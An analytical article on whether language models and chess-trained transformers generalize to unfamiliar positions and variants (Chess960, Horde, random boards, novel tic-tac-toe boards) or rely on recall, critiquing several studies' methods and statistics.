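Atomic chess was not new to the models. Internet chess servers have offered it since 1995, and people played 4.9 million games of it on Lichess in 2021. Lichess also provides lessons on atomic openings and endgames. *Andrey Volgin Wins Atomic Chess Championship 2026* (2026) reports on a Chess.com tournament with a prize fund of $2,500.

Some of the models' good atomic moves may therefore also have been recalled, which makes the collapse in their play without the rule ambiguous. Stating the rule may have let the models calculate explosions, or it may have prompted them to recall atomic games from training. Researchers could test this with a less familiar rule, such as explosions that also remove pawns. If the models played much worse even though the new game was no harder to calculate, they had probably relied on recall of atomic chess.

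Familiarity with atomic chess should have made the traps easier to avoid, so it doesn't explain the bad moves. The losses might well be larger in an equally difficult variant that nobody had played.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. It keeps the variant secret to reduce preparation for this particular test. But without the rules, outsiders can't check how often the best move in the familiar game would be a mistake, so a low score could mean either that a model was following habits from the familiar game or that the puzzles were hard. With atomic chess, anyone can look up the rules and work out why a move loses.

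## Shuffled starting positions and a changed objective in chess-trained networks

Companies rarely disclose the full training text of their general-purpose language models, so outsiders can't prove that a position or variant was missing from it. Some researchers therefore train transformers, the same kind of network as language models, on chess alone. They choose the training positions and can hold some back for testing. However, such a network can't read an explanation of a changed rule, because it only receives a position or a list of moves and returns a move.

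### Copying an engine's moves

*Behaviour cloning* means training a network to reproduce an expert's choices. In chess, the expert can be Stockfish. For a position *b* in which Stockfish prefers the move *m*, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log P(*m* | *b*)

where P(*m* | *b*) is the probability that the network gives to *m*. If this is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 0.01, the loss is 4.61. In a game, the network plays the move with the highest probability.

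The formula contains nothing about winning. But Stockfish chooses its moves by searching ahead, so a network might learn to work out some consequences of moves because this helps it predict Stockfish's choices. We therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether the network relies on recall.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared cloning with a method in which the network estimates the Win% after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The positions came from 10 million Lichess games, and Stockfish supplied the correct answers. In a smaller comparison based on 1 million games, the estimating network solved 83.3% of puzzles and the cloned one 65.7%. The estimating network had about 30 times as many training examples, but its lead in games between the networks only fell from 492 to 252 Elo points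 when both had the same number. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloned network did worse mainly because it learned only which move was best, not how good the other moves were.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested a 9-million-parameter estimating network on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting positions. The bishops always start on opposite colours, the king starts between the rooks, and Black's back row mirrors White's. The network's Lichess rating was 2,054 at normal blitz but 1,539 at Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the new positions differed too much from the training data for the network to handle.

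The 515-point drop from blitz to Chess960 is hard to interpret because Lichess rates the two games separately. Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. The 270-million-parameter version was rated 2,299 against other programs and 2,895 against people, a larger gap of 596 points.

Memorized openings don't obviously explain the drop either. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions before training, so common openings appeared only a handful of times in the network's training data. If the network relied on recall, it probably recalled more general patterns.

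Chess transformers have since become much stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) describes a design that added over 100 Elo to the engine Leela Chess Zero and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

### Positions missing from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran a much more thorough test in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (October 2025). They trained a 270-million-parameter network by behaviour cloning on the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The removed positions made up 0.43% of about 528 million.

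The researchers then tested the network on positions of these kinds, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards with two kings, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights. They checked whether the network's move was legal and whether it was among the best moves according to Stockfish. All figures are percentages:

| Test positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In its top 3 | In its top 10 |
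|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 79.5 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6 | 67.7 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 52.2 | 88.8 |
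| Starting positions with any shuffle | 97.0 | 22.8 | 49.9 | 84.6 |
| Rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.8 |

The network can output any of 1,968 moves, and only about 20 are legal in a starting position, so a random output would be legal about 1% of the time. Even on the boards full of knights, the network chose a legal move nine times out of ten, so it must have learned how pieces move in a way that doesn't depend on having seen the whole board before.

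All four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which can't move because it shields its own king from attack. But 342 puzzles had a pinned piece, so the network usually followed this rule too.

On the boards full of knights, the network agreed with Stockfish about as often as a random player would. A board with nine knights and three rooks allows about 70 legal moves, so a random choice would be Stockfish's top-ranked move 1.4% of the time and in its top ten 14% of the time. With so many extra pieces, White can win in many ways, so the low agreement doesn't prove that the network's moves were bad.

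The same caution applies to game positions with extra pieces. A player with three queens can usually win with almost any sensible move, so disagreeing with Stockfish may not reduce the chance of winning. Measuring the loss in Win% would have separated harmless disagreements from blunders. The top-ten column also leaves out positions with fewer than ten legal moves, many of them simple endgames.

A 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, has a more cautious title and calls the network's rule-following robust but its strategic reasoning "more limited".

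### The same first moves for different pieces

In the 959 unfamiliar Chess960 positions, the network's first move was to advance the pawn on d2 or c2 by two squares 72% of the time, while Stockfish chose one of these moves only 28% of the time. Stockfish varied its first move much more, and often advanced pawns near the edge of the board that the network almost never moved.

The network's moves depended partly on the arrangement of the pieces behind the pawns, even though its preference looks fixed. It matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, compared with the roughly 12% expected if it had made its moves in the same proportions regardless of the arrangement. The preference may not have weakened its play much, since several opening moves are often nearly equal in value.

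The other 34 first moves were illegal. If most of them would have been legal from the usual starting position, such as a knight move from a square that now holds a bishop, that would be good evidence of recall. Counting them could show whether this is the case.

### Legal moves under pressure

A chess network that almost always makes legal moves can still have weaknesses that a clever opponent could find. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks, the best of which made legal moves in up to 99.98% of test cases. They then built an opponent that picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

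One network, trained on 16 million Lichess games, made an illegal move in about 39% of games against this opponent. The figure rose to 67% when games began with 20 random moves and to 86% with 60. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the network made an illegal move in 50% of games after 60 random moves, compared with 11% after familiar openings.

These networks had a harder task than the one in the Chess960 test because they received a list of moves and had to track the board themselves. Their errors may come from losing track of a piece. Still, the results show that a network can follow the rules almost perfectly in ordinary games and much less reliably elsewhere.

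### What puzzles leave out

Extra pieces barely affected the network's puzzle results, but its agreement with Stockfish fell sharply in other positions. One reason is that a puzzle has a single clearly best move, often a forcing one such as a check or a capture, and such moves may look much the same on familiar and unfamiliar boards.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (May 2026) compares its 25-million-parameter puzzle network, KinGPT, with larger language models trained on chess. The best version of KinGPT found the right move in 84.6% of the positions from 300 checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model with extra training on chess games and writing, scored 27.9%. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT scored 70.3% and the 4-billion-parameter C1-4B scored 53.6%, although the two models answered different random samples.

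The paper concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison supports the weaker claim that good puzzle scores don't require a large model or any knowledge outside chess. It doesn't show how ChessGPT or C1-4B solves the puzzles.

Another version of KinGPT was trained only on games between copies of Stockfish. On the puzzles, it found the best move 2.2% of the time, and 28.3% of its moves were legal. The paper attributes this to the kind of positions in the training data. But this version was trained on 54,681 positions and the puzzle version on 13.3 million, so the amount of data could explain much of the difference.

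### Why the Chess960 results disagree

Mészáros and colleagues also had their network play full games. In each tournament, it faced five versions of Stockfish set to the lowest of its 21 skill levels, 0 to 4, with 100 games against each. For Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version of the engine that supports chess variants. The network also played on Lichess:

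| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-move rate | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place in the tournament | 3rd of 6 | 5th of 6 | 6th of 6 |
| Share of available points | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1,550 ± 45 | 1,571 ± 51 | 1,178 ± 68 |
| Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1,572 | 2,041 | 1,650 |
| Lichess games against people | 14% | 57% | 76% |

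The standard rating is for bullet, a very fast form of chess.

In the tournaments, the network was clearly worse at Chess960 than at standard chess, but on Lichess its two ratings were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way in both games, while people rely on patterns and memorized openings. If shuffling the pieces also makes human opponents worse, the network can play worse and still earn a similar rating.

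This is plausible, and it fits the earlier drop from 2,054 to 1,539, which came from games mostly against programs. But the Lichess comparison has several other problems:

- The opponents were different. Most were programs in bullet, and most were people in Chess960.
- The Chess960 rating is slightly higher than the standard one, yet it beats a smaller share of players.
- The network receives no record of earlier positions, so it can't tell when a repetition is about to cause a draw. It drew 41% of its bullet games but only 14% of its Chess960 games. If many of the bullet draws were games it should have won, its standard rating is too low.
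- The Chess960 figures fit together poorly. The network scored 30% against opponents with an average rating of 2,041. If they had all been about that strong, this would correspond to a rating of roughly 1,890, not 1,571. The opponents probably varied so much that their average means little.

The tournament is better evidence because the network faced the same engines in both games. Its score fell from 61% in standard chess to 36% in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides there. The unfamiliar arrangement must therefore have hurt the network's play after move ten, which suggests that it also relied on patterns from standard chess in the middlegame.

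### When the network imitates weak players

Learning to predict human moves gives a network another reason to play badly from a strange position. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million Lichess games. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, it scored 69.6% from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when the game began with 20 random moves.

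Random moves look like those of very weak players, so the most accurate prediction may be another weak move. Karvonen tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity. The probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill.

Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the network's internal activity in games by strong players and in games by weak players. Adding this difference, called a skill vector, to the network's activity during play raised its score after random openings to 43.2%, which recovered half of the loss without further training. The network evidently had abilities that it wasn't using, so it depended on familiar positions much less than the original drop suggested.

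This explanation applies less directly to the network of Mészáros and colleagues, which learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move regardless of how strong the original players were.

### Looking for chess concepts inside a network

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used probes to search the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues for six concepts that human players use. These include control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away). Experts labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept.

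Probes trained on standard chess did worse on Chess960. The accuracy of the best method fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The paper describes a general drop of 10–20% and attributes it to memorized patterns, but its results show smaller declines, between about 1 and 12 percentage points across all concepts and methods.

Even these declines may come partly from the test rather than the network. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 also did poorly, with accuracies between 56% and 76%. The Chess960 positions may be harder to classify, or 240 positions may be too few to train a good probe.

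It is also unclear how much the network's play depends on these concepts. In standard chess too, the probes became less accurate in the later layers, where the network is closer to choosing a move. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a departure from human ways of thinking. If so, a network could represent a human concept poorly and still play well. The tournament results are therefore much stronger evidence of trouble with Chess960 than the probes are.

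### Winning Horde without knowing the goal

Horde changes the objective for one side only. According to Lichess' *Horde*, White wins by checkmating Black's king, as usual. Black wins by capturing all the white pawns and any pieces that they have turned into. The game starts from this position:

```
8  r n b q k b n r
7  p p p p p p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . P P . . P P .
4  P P P P P P P P
3  P P P P P P P P
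2  P P P P P P P P
1  P P P P P P P P
   a b c d e f g h
```

The network thus plays White with the usual objective but a very strange army, and Black with a normal army but a new objective.

Mészáros and colleagues write that the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and that it played better with the new objective than with the usual one. The figure for Black appears to be a mistake. Their results table shows that the network lost 205 games as Black, with practically no draws, which leaves 45 wins. Adding the 31 wins as White gives 76 wins in 500 games, which matches the reported score of 15%.

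The comparison between colours also has to allow for the fact that Black has the easier side. In the games between engines, Black won 61% of the time. A fairer test is to compare the network with the weakest engine against the same four opponents, skill levels 1 to 4:

| Wins in 200 games with each colour | As White | As Black |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 | 24 |
| Weakest engine | 11 | 54 |

As White, the network did at least as well as the weakest engine, but as Black it won less than half as many games as the engine did. The engine has the correct objective built in, so we would expect this gap if the new objective was a particular problem for the network. Other weaknesses may have contributed, such as unfamiliarity with the rule that pawns on the first row can advance two squares.

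Mészáros and colleagues say the network won some games as Black because it had learned that capturing pieces is advantageous. But it had no training on Horde, and capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in standard chess too. In Horde, the same habit happens to bring Black closer to winning.

The network couldn't have adapted to the new objective, because its input contains only the position. If Black lost by capturing the last white piece, the network would still choose the same moves in the same positions, and its 45 wins would count as losses. Its success as Black therefore shows that some of what it learned from standard chess is useful in Horde, not that it was pursuing Horde's objective.

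By the same reasoning, its losses don't show that it failed to pursue a goal, because it was never given one. A program that makes every safe capture and otherwise moves at random would be a useful baseline. If it won about as often as the network, the habit of capturing would be enough to explain the network's wins. To test whether a model can work towards a new objective, researchers have to include the objective in the input, as they can with a general-purpose language model.

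## Random chess positions given to general language models

General-purpose language models, unlike the chess-trained networks, can read an instruction to find the best move. Pleiss and colleagues gave several of them this instruction for 1,500 chess positions, ranging from famous openings to boards very unlikely to arise in a real game. The rules and the objective stay the same, so no model can fail by misunderstanding a new rule. The test also has no conflict positions, so the argument that the models rely on recall depends on how quickly their play gets worse as the positions become less familiar.

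### Three sets of 500 positions

- The common openings each occur at least 1,000 times in Lichess' database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- The second set consists of positions after ten random legal moves by each side, or 20 half-moves. None of them is in the database, but nearly all the pieces are still on the board and many stand near their usual squares.
- For the scattered boards, a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It never gave a side two queens or more than eight pawns, and never left the player who had just moved in check.

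The models received each position in FEN and had to return one move, with an explanation of at most three sentences. Stockfish then graded the move.

On one scattered board, White is in check and has a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen. Moving the king to b6 escapes the check, and Black can't stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured on d4 with a knight. Both moves are illegal because they leave White's king in check. With more reasoning, GPT-5 escaped the check by capturing on d6, but this let Black stop the pawn and lost 992 centipawns. The random player chose the same move.

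### Worse moves and more illegal ones

Pleiss and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, at the lowest reasoning settings available. Losses are in centipawns:

| | Common openings | After 20 random half-moves | Scattered boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: average loss, legal moves only | 12 | 136 | 439 |
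| Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: average loss, legal moves only | 13 | 318 | 392 |

The figures for legal moves alone can be calculated from the other two rows, because every illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. On the scattered boards, this penalty accounts for 720 of Claude's 829.7 centipawns and 516 of Gemini's 728.6. In the openings, the two models' legal moves were about equally good, and Claude's average loss was higher almost entirely because it made 11 illegal moves and Gemini made one.

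The penalty doesn't account for the whole decline, because Gemini's legal moves also got worse. They lost 12 centipawns each in the openings, close to the engine's standard, and more than 400 each in the random positions.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models fail to generalize. A good move may be harder for anyone to find on an unfamiliar board, but the rules stay the same, so someone who knows them should play more slowly and still obey them. A neural network can also obey the rules on most moves in unfamiliar positions. The chess-trained network of Mészáros and colleagues chose legal moves nine times out of ten even on boards with up to 15 knights.

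### Checks on the scattered boards

The rules are indeed the same, but the scattered boards depend heavily on one that hardly matters in the openings. The player to move is in check on 54% of the scattered boards, compared with 3.4% of the positions after random moves and 0.4% of the openings. A check makes most moves illegal. In this invented position, it is White's turn, and Black's bishop on g7 attacks the white king on c3:

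```
8  . . . . k . . .
7  . . . . . . b .
6  N . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . K . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . R
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White has 26 moves if we ignore the danger to the king, but only six are legal, all of them king moves. A player who knew every rule except the ones about check would therefore look almost perfect in the openings but make illegal moves on about half of the scattered boards, because of the missing rules and not because the boards are strange.

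Something similar happened to GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It made an illegal move on 21.9% of the scattered boards where it was in check (about 59 boards) and on 0.9% of the others (about 2). Evidently, the strangeness of the boards alone gave it little trouble with the rules. The other models also made most of their illegal moves on the scattered boards when they were in check. But GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got worse even when it was not in check, with illegal moves rising from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on the scattered boards.

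A model that overlooks a check still fails to apply the rules of chess, but it is uncertain whether unfamiliarity with the position caused the failure. Only two of the 500 openings contain a check, far too few for a comparison. Researchers could easily collect more, since some very common openings include one, such as 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+. If a model answered these checks correctly but missed the ones on scattered boards, unfamiliarity would be a much better explanation for the misses.

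The scattered boards also have about a third less material than the openings and fewer legal moves, with an average of 20 compared with 26. The number of legal moves also varies far more from board to board. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge these differences and claim only an association between familiarity and performance. They suggest a further test with rare but reachable positions that match common ones in material and number of legal moves. Another option is to rotate the boards, as Arghal and colleagues did with mazes.

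A comprehension check would also help. The experiment has no separate questions about which piece stands on which square or whether the king is in check, so its results can't distinguish a model that misread the FEN from one that read it correctly and ignored the rules. Misreading is a real possibility because models receive text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and Pleiss and colleagues note that the FEN for a strange position may break into less familiar tokens. They argue that this would itself show dependence on the familiar. That's fair, but a model could depend on familiar text to read the board without choosing its moves from memory.

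### Answers that ran out of space

Another problem with Claude's 72.0% is that Claude hit the limit on answer length on 200 of the 500 scattered boards, but on only one of the other 1,000 positions. Anthropic's interface requires such a limit, and Pleiss and colleagues set it at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words, which was ample for a move and a short explanation. Each time Claude hit the limit, it had begun to reason in ordinary text, although the prompt specified a fixed format and nothing else.

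The researchers counted these cut-off answers as illegal moves unless they contained a legal move, because the prompt defined any departure from the format as a failure. This is the main reason 14.4% of all Claude's answers had no valid move notation, compared with less than 1% for every other model. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's share of illegal moves on the scattered boards falls to 54.3%, and its average loss from 830 centipawns to roughly 720, about the same as Gemini's.

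These lower figures may make Claude look better than it is, since it probably ran out of space on harder boards. But they show how much of its apparent disadvantage comes from the format. An answer that breaks off mid-analysis fails to follow instructions, but it is poor evidence of recall, because Claude seems to have been trying to work the position out.

The low reasoning settings limit the whole comparison in the same way, because they test what a model can do more or less at first sight. If a player has to answer without calculating, bad moves on a strange board don't show whether it could have calculated.

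### The comparison with random moves

A bad move may cost more on a scattered board than in an opening, where both sides have their pieces at home and few moves lose anything immediately. To allow for this, Pleiss and colleagues leave out illegal moves and compute, for each set,

normalized loss = average loss of the model's legal moves / average loss of random legal moves

A value of 1 means the model's legal moves are no better than random ones. In the openings, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of what the random player lost. On the scattered boards, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than the random player.

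The comparison probably favours the random player. The numerator leaves out the boards on which the model made an illegal move, most of which have a check, but the denominator includes them. A player in check may have only one legal move, which the random player then always plays, losing nothing. A fairer calculation would score the model and the random player on the same boards. The GPT models might still look weak, but perhaps not quite as weak as the random player.

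The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built around a neural network, with two seconds per move. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns on its best set to 53.7 on its worst, a ratio of about 14. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss on the scattered boards was about 16 times the loss in the openings. GPT-5 still played far worse than Leela on every set, but a large ratio alone is weak evidence of memorization, because a strong engine that searches ahead has one too. Leela learned from games against itself and may also rely partly on familiar patterns.

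### What more reasoning achieved

Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 at both minimal and moderate reasoning in September and October 2025. Some of the losses below follow from the percentages that they report:

| GPT-5 | Common openings | After 20 random half-moves | Scattered boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 11.72 | 72 | 298.81 |
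| Reduction in centipawns | 40 | 420 | 547 |
| Reduction in per cent | 77 | 85 | 65 |
| Tokens per position, moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Percentage reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

The reduction in centipawns is the right measure of how much reasoning helps in practice, and it is largest on the scattered boards. The difference in loss between the scattered boards and the openings also shrank, from 795 centipawns to 287. The percentage reduction was smaller on the scattered boards, so performance on them fell further behind in relative terms. The loss there was 16 times as high as in the openings with minimal reasoning and 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. But GPT-5's loss in the openings was close to zero, so even small changes in it can change this ratio greatly.

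Pleiss and colleagues rely most on the last row. Each token of written reasoning helps less as the positions become less familiar, and they infer from this that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

But the number of tokens almost guarantees this result, because a reduction can't exceed 100%. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly on the scattered boards with the 16,953 tokens it used, the figure would have been 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, below the 7.2% it achieved after random moves and the 22.5% in the openings.

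One way around this is to assume that, within each type of position, every 1,000 tokens remove the same share of the remaining loss. That share is about 35% in the openings, 15% after random moves and 6% on the scattered boards, which keeps the researchers' ranking. But in absolute terms, 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 12, 36 and 32 centipawns respectively, which reverses their main contrast.

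Even where the ranking holds, it is weak evidence about memory. Hard problems take more work, so someone who calculated every position from scratch would also gain less per minute on the harder ones. The largest percentage reduction, 85%, came in positions missing from the database, where GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves. If reasoning helped mainly by retrieving known positions, it should have helped most in the openings.

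The same caution applies to the finding that progress is slowing. From GPT-3.5 (2023) to GPT-4o (2024), the average loss fell by 71% in the openings, 35% after random moves and 9% on the scattered boards. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 (2025), it fell by 70%, 11% and 6%. This trend covers only two steps, and the second uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Each answer also gave the move in a second notation, as a start square and a target square. In that notation, GPT-4o lost 849 centipawns per move on the scattered boards, while GPT-5 lost 838 with minimal reasoning and 287 with moderate reasoning. Progress on unfamiliar boards had therefore nearly stopped or was very fast, depending on GPT-5's reasoning setting.

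### Imitating a weak player

As with the chess-trained networks, random moves may suggest weak players, and a general-purpose model may imitate such players even if it could find a better move. This is another possible explanation, and it doesn't involve remembered moves.

Karvonen's 2024 experiments are the best evidence for this. Applying the skill vector, which pushes a network towards strong play, recovered about half of the performance the larger network lost after random openings. The effect was similar in a smaller network with 25 million parameters, which scored 49.6% from the normal start, 15.7% after 20 random moves, and 31.3% when the skill vector was applied after the random moves.

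The push raised the larger network's score by more than 26 points after random moves but by less than 3 from the normal start. It helped mainly where the network had a reason to imitate weak players, which suggests that it doesn't simply make a network better at chess. Luck doesn't explain the low scores after random openings either, because any games decided by luck would pull the scores towards 50%, and the networks fell far below that.

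The probe labelled nearly all the games with random openings as low-skill, but this is less convincing evidence. It had learned to sort real games into two groups, those by players rated below 1,550 and those by players rated above 2,050. It had no category for other games, so it assigned even very strange games to one of these two groups.

Karvonen's blog post about the experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), leaves open why the intervention recovered only half of the loss. The networks may really have had trouble with unfamiliar positions, or a less crude method might have recovered more.

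It's doubtful how much of this applies to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, because companies train such models further to follow instructions, and Pleiss and colleagues asked for the strongest move. Karvonen makes a similar distinction between GPT-3, which only continued text, and later chat models. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-3 invented a date. It could do better if the prompt told it how to respond to nonsense, and later chat models don't need that instruction. The models in the newer experiment also saw only a position, without the random moves that led to it. A strange position may still suggest bad players, but the scattered boards hardly look like a game between players of any strength.

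The strongest objection to imitation as an explanation is that Gemini made illegal moves on half of the scattered boards. Game records include weak players' bad moves, but those moves are legal, and Karvonen expected a good text predictor to continue a random opening with weak but legal moves. Imitation could therefore raise the loss from legal moves, especially in the second set, but it can't explain the illegal ones.

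Researchers could test for imitation by giving a model the same FEN with different accounts of where the position came from. One prompt might say that two grandmasters had reached it, another that two beginners had, and a third that someone had composed it as a puzzle. The best move is the same in all three, so any difference in the quality of the model's moves would have to come from the account.

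Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could also check whether it represents the board correctly. Karvonen's probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time. When Karvonen erased a piece from the larger network's internal representation, 92.0% of its moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% before the erasure. A similar test of an open-weight general-purpose model on random positions would show whether it makes illegal moves because it represents the board incorrectly or because it fails to use a correct representation properly.

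### Human experts on random boards

Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on their positions, so we don't know how much worse a good human player would do. The most famous experiment with random boards, reported in Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), tested memory. A master, a strong club player and a beginner saw each position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. In middlegame positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

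The earlier result came from only three players and was too clear-cut. A later review of such experiments, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), found that strong players generally recall even random positions somewhat better than weak players do, although the difference is much smaller than for real positions.

Chase and Simon's explanation is that masters remember familiar groups of pieces as single units. They connect this with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's earlier finding that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but are much better at coming up with the right ones. If masters find candidate moves by recognizing familiar groups, they should also choose worse moves when the pieces are placed at random. We would then expect some of the models' decline from any expert, including one who is certainly trying to win.

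But remembering a board is a different task from choosing a move. In *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) had people choose moves in either four ordinary positions or scrambled versions of them, with four minutes for each. A move counted as good if Stockfish listed it among the best and it left the player with an advantage. Five players rated above 1,900 found 6 good moves out of 20 in the ordinary positions, and five others found 5 out of 20 in the scrambled ones. For players rated below 1,400, the numbers were 3 and 2. The groups are far too small to rule out a large decline, but the results show no sign that the stronger players were helpless on scrambled boards.

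On illegal moves, Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan, in which experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when detecting checks. Replacing the usual chess symbols with unfamiliar letters slowed both groups down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This supports the view that people keep to the rules when the display is strange. But detecting a check in a simplified task is easier than finding a legal move on a full board. People also normally see the board, while the models had to reconstruct it from the FEN, a line of code. A fair comparison would give human players only the FEN and no way to draw the board, and they might well overlook some checks too.

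### Where the models stand at ordinary chess

Gemini 3 Flash, which broke the rules on half of the scattered boards, was among the best language models at ordinary chess at the time. *Game Arena*, which covers models available in February 2026, rated it 1,297, just behind Gemini 3 Pro at 1,325 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 933. These ratings set the weakest model at 0, so they are not comparable with human ratings. *Game Arena*'s conditions were easier than those of the scattered-board experiment, because the models ran at their default settings and could retry up to three times after an illegal move.

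The games show a milder version of the same decline. By Stockfish's estimate, the models were roughly level early on and drew apart in the middlegame. Illegal moves also became more common as the games went on. We would expect this if familiar openings hide differences in ability. But the weaker models were usually losing by then, and a losing player tends to face more threats and checks, so unfamiliarity is again only one possible cause.

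Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) does include human players. Its 100 positions come from games that begin with six random moves by each side and continue with Stockfish playing at various strengths, so they are new but much more natural than the scattered boards. In December 2025, the best model found the single best move in less than 40% of them. Five people rated from 1,700 to 2,400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. The puzzles they tried were slightly harder than average for AI models, so good club players were clearly ahead at that time.

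That was a year ago, and language models have since become much stronger at chess. In November 2026, ChessBenchLLM rated Gemini 4 at about 2,200, which suggests a level few club players reach, though the rating is based on few games. A model that strong must cope with many middlegame positions it has never seen. It is unknown whether it would also notice the checks on a board of randomly placed pieces.

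## Tic-tac-toe on new boards, and how people handle unfamiliar games

Tic-tac-toe has two advantages over chess for this kind of test. A program can work out every line of play, even on somewhat larger boards, and researchers have recorded hundreds of people playing similar games for the first time.

### Four boards

Mishra, Liu and colleagues released *TTT-Bench* in June 2025. They tested 28 reasoning models on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three games they had made up.

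- The ordinary game has a three-by-three board, and three marks in a line win.
- The double board joins two ordinary boards along a shared column. A line must lie within one of the two boards.
- In the cube game, two cubes share a face and the players mark corners. Four marks in the same plane of one cube win.
- In the squares game, played on a five-by-five grid, four marks win if they form a small square, either upright with sides of length 1 or tilted with sides of length √2.

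The double board looks like this, with C, F and I belonging to both halves:

```
A B C J K
D E F L M
G H I N O
```

A-B-C and C-J-K are winning lines, but B-C-J is not.

| | Ordinary | Double | Cubes | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells or corners | 9 | 15 | 12 | 25 |
| Winning lines or shapes | 8 | 15 | 23 | 25 |
| Free cells when the model has to move | 4–5 | 8–9 | 5–7 | 18–19 |

### How a program wrote the questions

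Each question describes the rules, lists the moves so far and asks where one of the players should go next. A program generated the positions and found the answers. It discarded positions in which someone had already won, and those in which the player who had just moved had a *fork*, two ways to win on the next turn, only one of which the opponent can stop. It then applied three rules in order:

1. If the player can win immediately, the winning moves are correct.
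2. If not, and the opponent threatens to win, the blocking move is correct.
3. If neither applies, any move that creates a fork is correct.

The program dropped positions that none of the rules covered. The final set has 412 questions, about 100 per game.

In one question about the ordinary board, X holds A and H, O holds B and C, and it is X's turn:

```
A B C        X O O
D E F        . . .
G H I        . X .
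```

| X plays | With best replies by O | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| G | X threatens to win at D and at I. O can stop only one, so X wins. | Yes |
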